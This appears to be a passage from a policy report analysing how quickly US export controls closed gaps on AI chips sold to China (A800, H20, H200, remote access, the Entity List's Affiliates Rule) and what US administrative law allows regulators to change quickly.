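Nvidia had a head start on the redesign because the government had sent it a letter on 26 August 2022 requiring licences for the A100, its successor the H100, and future chips that matched the A100 in both processing and link speed. When Reuters reported the A800's existence on 7 November, Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter.

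In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, producing the H800. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but the rule did not cap processing for chips with slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after BIS had closed this gap. The new rule stopped further sales, but Chinese companies kept the chips they already had.

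The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it therefore dropped the link test and controlled every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, the combination the EU adopted in 2026. The A800 exceeded the new limits by 4 per cent on TPP and 2 per cent on density.

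BIS spent only part of the year deciding whether to act. It also had to answer 43 sets of public comments, and it consulted its technical advisory committees on new limits. Companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the processing score, and BIS agreed that its instructions were inadequate. The second rule was clearer as a result, but Nvidia could sell the A800 while BIS prepared the rule.

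BIS released the new rule on 17 October 2023 and delayed most provisions by thirty days. Companies had asked for longer delays, but BIS replied that waiting six months in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its main data-centre chips, which shortened the time to closure for the A800 to 350 days.

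### The H20 and the limits of 2023

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described the H20 on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new limits took effect. The 2023 rule has a lower tier for less powerful data-centre chips, which exporters may send to China without a licence if they notify BIS first and it does not object. A chip enters this tier with either of two combinations:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
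- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It falls short of the first combination only on TPP, by 32, or 1.3 per cent, and of the second only on density, which at 2.91 is 9 per cent too low. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without notifying anyone.

By removing the link test, BIS had also allowed Nvidia to give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the speed of the A800's. The H20's memory is also faster than the original H100's, according to Nvidia's specifications. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, so the H20 was more useful for that work than would be expected from its TPP, which was only 15 per cent of the H100's.

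Whether this was a gap depends on the purpose of the control. In 2023 BIS was mainly concerned with training advanced models, for which the H20 was a poor substitute. Critics of the sales worried more about the computing power available to run models, which became more important as developers built systems that do long calculations before answering. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), but Nvidia kept selling the H20, which contains such memory.

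On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed, two features that the published limits did not cover. The letter took effect at once, seventeen months after the first report of the chip.

### Letters to single companies and catch-all controls

BIS's fastest tool is a letter telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. Its regulations allow this even if the product is on no control list. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments, and the requirement can bind the company the day the letter arrives.

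The letters build on catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items because of their intended use or user. The 2022 rule added one for certain items going to supercomputers in China. Catch-all controls usually apply only if the exporter knows of the prohibited use or is aware that it is highly probable. Such knowledge is often hard to prove, particularly when a customer does both civilian and military work. After receiving a letter, a company can no longer claim that it did not know it needed a licence.

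TSMC's case shows how quickly the US government can act. On 22 October 2024 Reuters reported that researchers had found a TSMC-made chip in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The US government sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November, twenty days after the report. Existing rules already restricted supplies to Huawei, so the letter mainly addressed a failure of detection. Less than three months after the report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) for chip foundries and packaging companies generally.

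A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to write to each competitor separately. In April 2025, Nvidia's rival AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its own chip for China. Other companies and allied governments may not know what a letter contains unless the recipient announces it. Nvidia and AMD announced theirs because they had to tell shareholders about lost sales, but a private company might not disclose its letter. Letters therefore work best as a stopgap while the agency writes a general rule. BIS wrote such a rule for TSMC's chips but never published a threshold that covered the H20.

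### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

On 14 July 2025, 96 days after the H20 letter, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to approve its licences. Officials began granting them in August, under an arrangement that gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The licence requirement remained but no longer stopped the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

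President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) confirmed that officials would consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the new policy took effect on 15 January 2026, while the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance.

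The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 easily qualifies, but its newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The policy also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Nine months after it stopped sales of the H20, the government was prepared to license the H200, a chip with 6.7 times the TPP. An agency that can close a gap in a day can also reopen it quickly, and this won't be visible in the control list, where the H200 was still above the published limit throughout. Supporters of the change could say that the buyer still needed permission and that the government had attached conditions.

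### Renting chips in other countries

In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese AI companies under US restrictions were renting computing power to get round the controls. In its October 2023 rule, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres outside China and buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

The 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company therefore could not open a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and import chips for it without a licence. It was much less clear whether a Malaysian company could import the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. BIS asked cloud companies for suggestions, including on rules for checking customers.

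BIS had contributed to the uncertainty. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the agency that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent the user no hardware, software or technology. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate did not.

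The Biden administration tried a broader solution, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for eighteen allies and limits on how much computing power many other countries could import. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies generally had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would hold back innovation and damage relations with countries that were not among the eighteen.

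BIS had no replacement ready. It issued guidance in May 2025 that recommended closer scrutiny of large data centres, but companies were unsure which of the older requirements remained. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

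BIS now argues that the 2023 rule also covers rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for discovering a prohibition that had supposedly existed all along. If BIS is right, the largest rentals have been illegal since November 2023 and the remaining problem was enforcement. But companies could hardly be expected to work this out from a rule that did not mention renting, so the later date is a fairer measure of when the gap closed.

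### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026. It was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for 19 November according to National Law Review (2026). Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

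The number is an aggregate, which BIS calculates by adding up the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100, the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips},$$

or 95 servers with eight chips each. A customer would reach it with 334 of the newer B200s. The test counts only the computing power that covered companies can use, so a data centre with 10,000 H100s may rent them 757 without a licence. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, a single Chinese company could have rented up to 5,000.

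WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed exports of 26,900,000 TPP a year to each customer without a licence. The new limit still allows enough computing power for a major training run. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, which 757 chips could provide in about five months.

BIS has tried to prevent customers from splitting their work between sites. It counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, even when the connection is only digital. A supplier must also find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The obligation continues after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer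 needs a licence for chips it already has.

Data centres that were already providing such access before publication have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. If the rule takes effect on 19 November as scheduled, that period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define the "significant" computing power to which this deadline applies, or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

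The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, 22 months after BIS issued it and 18 months after the government dropped plans to enforce it. The repeal removes that rule's country tiers and controls on model weights.

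The rule does not apply to computing rented from data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It also exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content, provided someone files a report with BIS. A court may narrow the rule further, since BIS had supported the bill in Congress that would have given it clearer authority.

### Did Megaspeed prompt the rule?

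Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week before BIS released the rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. In another article, National Law Review (2026) reports that he was reinstated and attributes the "nearly immediate rules" to the controversy.

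The controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already completing the rule and that it might help answer the department's critics. BIS had been asking about rented computing since 2023, and officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages in a week.

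The allegations only partly match the rule. Megaspeed's rental business is the kind of service the data-centre test covers. Secretly shipping chips to China was already illegal, and the new licences for Malaysia and Singapore address that risk more directly. The case does not appear to have led to a separate chip rule.

The government knew about Megaspeed well before November 2026. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China. If so, diplomatic concerns caused the delay, and a faster procedure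 would not have prevented it.

The ownership rule for subsidiaries of listed companies has also been caught up in trade negotiations.

### Stockpiling, smuggling and results

Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, because the US might soon ban each new chip made for their market. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year, about 100,000 A800s, and another $4 billion for 2024. The October rule came before most of those deliveries. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the government stopped it from exporting them, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Not all of these purchases were stockpiling, since demand for AI computing was rising anyway.

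Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported sales of at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the H20 letter. Tighter limits on legal chips may have encouraged some of this trade, and a better threshold would do little to stop it.

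Supporters of the controls argue that China would have far more computing power without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because DeepSeek is one of the companies the controls were meant to restrict, but it does not show how much the controls slowed Chinese AI overall. DeepSeek later produced a very capable model with chips it could buy legally.

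Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market because of them and that they had encouraged Chinese competitors to develop their own chips. Nvidia had a large financial interest in ending the controls, but some American businesses had raised the same concern with BIS after the first rule. Both sides may be partly right, because a chip shortage that holds back Chinese AI companies today also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. Closing gaps in the controls faster would increase both effects.

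## The Entity List and the ownership rule for subsidiaries

Unlike chip thresholds, which restrict what a buyer can get, the Entity List restricts who can buy. A listed company may only need a subsidiary with a different name to avoid it, whereas avoiding a threshold means redesigning a product. On 29 September 2025, BIS tried to deal with this through an interim final rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that extended the list to companies owned by listed parties. The United States suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

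### Adding a name

BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 because of concerns about nuclear proliferation and later widened the grounds for listing (BIS 2008). Officials can now list a foreign party if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US national security or foreign policy. According to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, the list had about 3,400 entries in September 2025, about 1,100 of them Chinese. When an exporter applies for a licence to supply a listed party, BIS usually presumes that it will refuse.

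A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds names by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove or change an entry. Unlike a Wassenaar member, a single department therefore cannot block an addition, but it can keep a company on the list indefinitely. The committee reviews the whole list once a year, and any member can propose a change at any time. BIS publishes new entries in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, usually with immediate effect and without asking for comments first.

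### Why a list of names is easy to avoid

Until the Affiliates Rule, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard. A listed company's restrictions also applied to its branches, even those trading under another name. A subsidiary is a legally separate company, so it could go on buying American goods unless BIS listed it as well. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS said that this standard could encourage listed companies to create new firms to deceive exporters, and that it had put substantial effort into adding affiliates one group at a time.

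Three Chinese cases show how long this could take:

| First listing | Related companies | When BIS listed them |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, May 2019, with 68 affiliates | 46 more affiliates, then another 38 | August 2019 and August 2020 |
| Inspur Group, March 2023 | Six subsidiaries, including its server maker | March 2025 |
| Sugon, June 2019 | Nettrix, a server maker that former Sugon executives founded | March 2025 |

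The intervals run from three months to almost six years. They measure how long the related companies stayed off the list, not how long anyone used them for evasion. Most of Huawei's affiliates were ordinary parts of a large business that existed before 2019. Inspur's server maker also existed before its parent was listed, so a substitute was available immediately. Nettrix is closer to a true replacement, and *The New York Times* reported on its links with Sugon in August 2024, seven months before BIS listed it.

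There seems to be no reliable count of how often listed companies buy through unlisted ones. The research firm Kharon, cited by Reuters, expected the Affiliates Rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries, mostly in Russia and China but with hundreds in the EU and Britain. Kharon was counting companies with listed owners, many of which may never have bought anything for a parent.

BIS was still listing affiliates by name in November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six related companies. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, any Megaspeed subsidiary that BIS did not name is outside the listing. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, also criticized BIS for leaving out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. The omission matters more for weaker chips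 than for Nvidia's best ones, which a separate rule controls wherever they are made.

### Working through an ownership chain

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 per cent of it, directly or through other companies. The stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company if two listed parties own 30 and 20 per cent of it. The rule also applies to owners on BIS's list of military end users and to owners under certain Treasury sanctions.

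BIS gave an example with two listed companies, A and B, which own 35 and 15 per cent of Company C. Neither holds half of C, but together they do, so C is restricted. C in turn owns half of Company D, and this makes D restricted too. The listed companies' combined economic interest in D is small:

$$0.5 \times (35\% + 15\%) = 25\%$$

An exporter checks each link in the ownership chain in turn, rather than multiplying the stakes along it. If restricted companies own at least half of the next company, the exporter treats that company as restricted before moving on.

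This method can also leave a company unrestricted when listed parties hold a much larger interest in it. Suppose that A owns 49 per cent of C and no other listed party has a stake. C is then unrestricted, and so is any company that C owns outright. A's economic interest in such a company is 49 per cent, nearly twice the interest that was enough to restrict D.

When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply. In BIS's example, sales to A need a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Sales to B need a licence only for items on the main control list, and BIS considers each application on its merits. Sales to C face the same restrictions as sales to A, and would even if A held the 15 per cent stake and B the 35. Exporters to C can use a licence exception only if it is available for both owners.

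The exporter has to find out who owns its customer, and it can be liable for an unlicensed sale even if it made an honest mistake. If it knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but not how much, it has to find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. Significant minority stakes and shared directors are warning signs that call for more checks, but they do not automatically trigger the restrictions.

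All this makes the rule harder to use than a list. Exporters can search the government's screening list by name, but the list would no longer include every restricted company. Ownership records are poor in some countries. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) warned of "highly consequential compliance challenges" across many industries. In Diver's terms, the rule fits its purpose better but is less accessible.

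The ownership rule also restricts some harmless companies, because it relies on who owns them and not on evidence of what they have done. An affiliate can ask the committee for an exemption, but this means changing its owner's entry, which needs a unanimous vote.

BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would result in 245 fewer licence applications. That is a low number if thousands of subsidiaries are affected. Many sellers would probably have stopped selling to the customer rather than apply for a licence that BIS was likely to refuse.

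### A 49 per cent stake

A listed company can avoid the rule by selling enough of its shares in a subsidiary to bring its stake below 50 per cent. A trade lawyer told Reuters that listed companies might restructure and that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue". For example, a listed company that owns 50 per cent of a supplier could sell 1 per cent to a friendly investor and keep its board seats and management rights. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* confirms that control without sufficient ownership does not trigger the restrictions.

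Some restructuring is genuine, as when Huawei sold its Honor phone brand to a group of Chinese buyers in November 2020. Honor was soon able to buy American components again. But an exporter would struggle to tell a real sale from one in which the buyer takes instructions from the seller. The ownership test also misses new companies started by former employees, such as Nettrix, if the old employer owns no part of them.

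BIS knew about these weaknesses and asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 per cent. The committee can still list a company below the threshold if it has evidence against that company. A lower threshold would catch more affiliates but also more ordinary investments, and listed companies could still arrange their holdings to stay below it. The EU and Britain count control as well as ownership in their asset freezes. This makes their test harder to avoid by selling a few shares, but companies have to judge what counts as control in each case.

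BIS copied its 50 per cent threshold from the Treasury, which has applied one to its own sanctions list since 2008. At first the Treasury looked at each sanctioned owner separately, so two of them could hold 49 per cent each without the rule covering the company. It started adding their stakes together in August 2014. The Treasury's rule has more severe effects than BIS's, because Americans generally cannot do business with a company it covers and have to freeze its property. BIS argued that exporters already checked ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule and could use the same methods for the Entity List.

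For advanced AI chips, the headquarters test in the 2023 chip rule already covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even if no company in the group is on a list. But the test works only if people apply it. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese companies had bought AI chips through foreign subsidiaries before BIS restated the requirement in May 2026. One unnamed source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, which is not enough evidence for a firm estimate.

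The four tests were in the following state in late November 2026:

| Test | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Legally distinct standard | Companies on the Entity List and their branches | In force again since 10 November 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule | Also foreign companies in which listed parties hold at least 50% | Suspended |
| Treasury's 50 per cent rule | Companies in which people under blocking sanctions hold at least 50% | In force |
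| Headquarters test for AI chips | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country on the arms embargo list, or in Macau | In force |

The suspension therefore matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for chipmaking equipment, components and other goods that listed companies want.

### Six weeks in force

The rule took effect on the day BIS released it, although a temporary licence allowed some sales to newly restricted affiliates until 28 November. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious".

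The rule also had effects outside China. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government gave itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, citing serious management failings. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. After the Dutch intervention, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production.

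On 9 October China also announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, under which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China would suspend the October restrictions. According to National Law Review, China would also issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

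The suspension began on 10 November 2025. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the agency would use the year to continue evaluating the security interests involved, and the rule would automatically take effect again on 10 November 2026.

### When the suspension ends

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in late September 2026 that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but BIS filed the notice extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule only on 5 November. As National Law Review (2026) pointed out, companies could only assume for those six weeks that the rule would stay suspended. The *Federal Register* published the notice on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension.

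Published summaries differ on the suspension's new end date, partly because the official text is inconsistent. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the date the rule takes effect, while Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes the suspension as lasting through that day. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) uses "through January 10, 2027" in its summary but "until January 10, 2027" in the section on dates.

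The 2025 notice helps to resolve this, because it suspended the rule "until November 9, 2026" and set its return for 10 November. BIS evidently counted the last date as part of the suspension. On the same reading, the rule will return on 11 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. The two readings differ only on Sunday 10 January, but an exporter with a shipment due that day would be safer treating the rule as in force.

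Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that, during the suspension, exporters must still meet the rule's new duty to resolve doubts about ownership. That appears to be wrong, because BIS suspended every change the rule had made, including the warning sign that created this duty. Exporters do still have the older duty to investigate suspicious transactions.

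### Was the suspension worth it?

The best case for the suspension is that the United States got something valuable in return. A long shortage of rare earths could have stopped American factories, including some that supply the armed forces, and that might have damaged security more than another year of purchases by subsidiaries. The loss of control was also limited, because every company on the Entity List stayed there, and the Treasury's rule and the headquarters test for AI chips continued to apply. Companies gained time to check their customers, which they lacked when the rule took effect overnight. Because BIS did not repeal the rule, the government could still threaten to bring it back if China broke the agreement.

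The main criticism of the suspension is that BIS, when it adopted the rule, had called the old standard "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests. BIS did not explain in either suspension notice why the old standard had become acceptable, and it said in both that it had not considered the public comments on the rule. Crowell & Moring also found no substantive public reason other than the truce for the extension.

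The suspension gives listed companies fourteen months to stockpile goods or reduce their stakes, and they know exactly which ownership threshold to avoid. It also helps companies whose governments gave nothing in return. Baker McKenzie notes that it applies to listed parties everywhere, including Russian ones. China may also have learned that restricting its own exports can persuade the United States to withdraw a control, which would make future rules of this kind less credible.

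Much of the criticism depends on what unlisted subsidiaries have bought since November 2025, and there are no public figures for that. Part of it is persuasive without them, because the government could have suspended the rule only for Chinese-owned companies, unless China had insisted on a wider suspension.

The committee must vote unanimously to remove a single company from the Entity List, but BIS needed no such vote to free thousands of subsidiaries at once by suspending the Affiliates Rule, which covered them. BIS could suspend the rule as quickly as it had issued it because Congress has exempted such measures from the usual requirement to consult the public first.

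## What US law allows a regulator or a treaty body to change quickly

Few American regulators can change their rules as quickly as BIS did with the Affiliates Rule. An agency enforcing an AI prohibition inside the United States would normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules. American courts also do not automatically treat a treaty body's decisions as law.

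### The ordinary route

Under the APA, an agency publishes a proposed rule, states its legal authority and invites written comments. It must consider the comments and, as Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains, respond to the significant ones. The final rule must state its basis and purpose, and normally takes effect at least thirty days after publication. For major rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, a separate law extends the wait to sixty days so that Congress can review them. People harmed by a rule can ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency gave inadequate reasons. An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule, so correcting a list can take as long as writing it.

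Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on where the count starts. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes research by Yackee and Yackee that found a median of twelve months and a mean of eighteen from proposal to final rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 401 days from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda, excluding any time in court. For rules with large economic effects, the campaign group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years from the same starting point, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average rose to more than four years when the agency had asked for comments before proposing the rule. A prohibition that affected large AI companies would probably be among these slower rules.

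### Exceptions for urgency and foreign affairs

An agency can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking public comments if it finds "for good cause" that those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read this exception narrowly and usually expect evidence of a specific harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). One court let the aviation regulator issue immediate safety rules after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months.

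The agency must also act quickly once it knows about the danger. The Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for an emergency COVID-19 rule, but lower courts have rejected claims of urgency after delays of six to eight months. BIS took eleven months to respond to Nvidia's A800 chip, a delay that would have made it hard for an ordinary agency to show good cause.

Courts sometimes accept that advance notice would cause harm. In the 1970s they allowed immediate controls on oil prices, because producers who knew a price increase was coming could have held back their oil. But a court rejected a similar argument about energy construction projects, because developers plan these long in advance and the regulator had no evidence they could speed them up. A regulator lowering a training-compute threshold could argue that notice would lead AI developers to start large training runs early, but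 it would need evidence that they had the chips to do so. The argument would be weaker for a ban on a harmful practice, which companies cannot stockpile.

Outside emergencies, agencies rarely use these shortcuts for important rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, identified 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies issued 128 of these as interim or direct final rules without first publishing a proposal, and 55 of those responded to COVID-19. Interim rules can also last a long time. An analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies never issued a final version of 69 per cent of interim rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in President Trump's first term. Agencies have a legal reason to issue one, because courts are less likely to strike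 down a rule if the agency has since considered comments and made the rule final.

The APA also exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that this exception covers all federal efforts to control the movement of people across the border, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025). His declaration, reproduced in NAFSA's *DOS Determines Immigration APA Foreign Affairs Function*, also covers transfers of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items". If courts accept this reading, agencies could use the exception for rules on sending AI models abroad. It would be much harder to use for rules on American companies whose systems harm American users.

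### Why BIS is different

BIS does not need to show good cause to skip public comment, because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most of its work under that act from the APA's rules on public comment and court review. The section does require the President to notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, and to explain the change. GAO's *Export Controls* reports that BIS gave the risk of stockpiling as one reason for the way it published its chip rules.

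Section 1758 of the same act sets up a slower process for emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Several departments jointly identify these technologies, and the process must include a public comment period. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* traces the section to an earlier bill that would have given power over some American investments abroad to the committee that reviews foreign investment. Congress chose a more open export-control process instead.

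The requirement to consult applies to identifying a technology, but the text at FindLaw also lets BIS impose interim controls, including by telling a company that it needs a licence. Section 1762's exemption from court review further weakens the requirement. It covers section 1758, so a company could not use the APA to sue BIS for skipping the comments.

This process started slowly. In November 2018, BIS asked for help with criteria for identifying emerging technologies but proposed no controls. It later proposed controls on four toxins, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS stopped classifying technologies as either emerging or foundational in order to act faster. In August 2022, BIS used an interim final rule to control four more technologies, including two semiconductor materials and software for designing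 advanced chips. But Wassenaar Arrangement members had already agreed on those controls in December 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*.

BIS issued its September 2024 quantum and chip controls as another interim final rule. It cited section 1758 only for the duty to propose the controls to the relevant international regime. The government still listed the final rule as planned for September 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

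The slower track produced at least one ordinary proposal, but BIS often relied on the faster procedure. Public comments may not have caused the delay, because departments also had to agree on which technologies were essential to national security, and that would have been difficult in private too.

### What still constrains BIS

Other parts of the government can delay a BIS rule before the public sees it. In June 2026 BIS sent an interim final rule on critical technologies under section 1758 to the White House's regulatory review office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also help decide many controls. These reviews can improve a rule, but they also let several officials hold it up, and the officials have no public deadline for agreeing.

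Companies can still bring constitutional claims. A developer might argue that a ban on publishing a model's weights restricts free speech, as programmers argued about encryption software in the 1990s. Companies can also claim that BIS exceeded its powers, although this is harder without the APA.

Congress can change the law or use the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect. Section 1762 does not mention that act. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) examines a May 2025 press release in which the government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department argued that it had only taken a first step towards repeal. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, but concluded that the decision to stop enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent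 to Congress.

GAO issued this decision a year after the press release, and Senator Elizabeth Warren placed it in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The decision did not restore enforcement. Congress can reject a rule only if both houses pass a resolution, which the President can veto. Agencies do not always follow the act's waiting period. In another review, GAO (2026) found that 119 of 462 major rules from the Biden years had effective dates inconsistent with it.

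### An AI prohibition inside the United States

Section 1762 would not cover a ban on using AI to manipulate American consumers, for example. Congress would first have to pass a law that created the ban or gave an agency the power to create it. The agency would then have to follow the APA unless Congress exempted it.

Such an exemption would have a partial precedent in federal drug law, which lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug after thirty days' notice to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though people who break the ban can go to prison. Drug makers, like chip designers, can change a product slightly so that a list no longer covers it. But the drug power applies to identifiable substances, and an agency would find it harder to define a harmful AI practice in thirty days.

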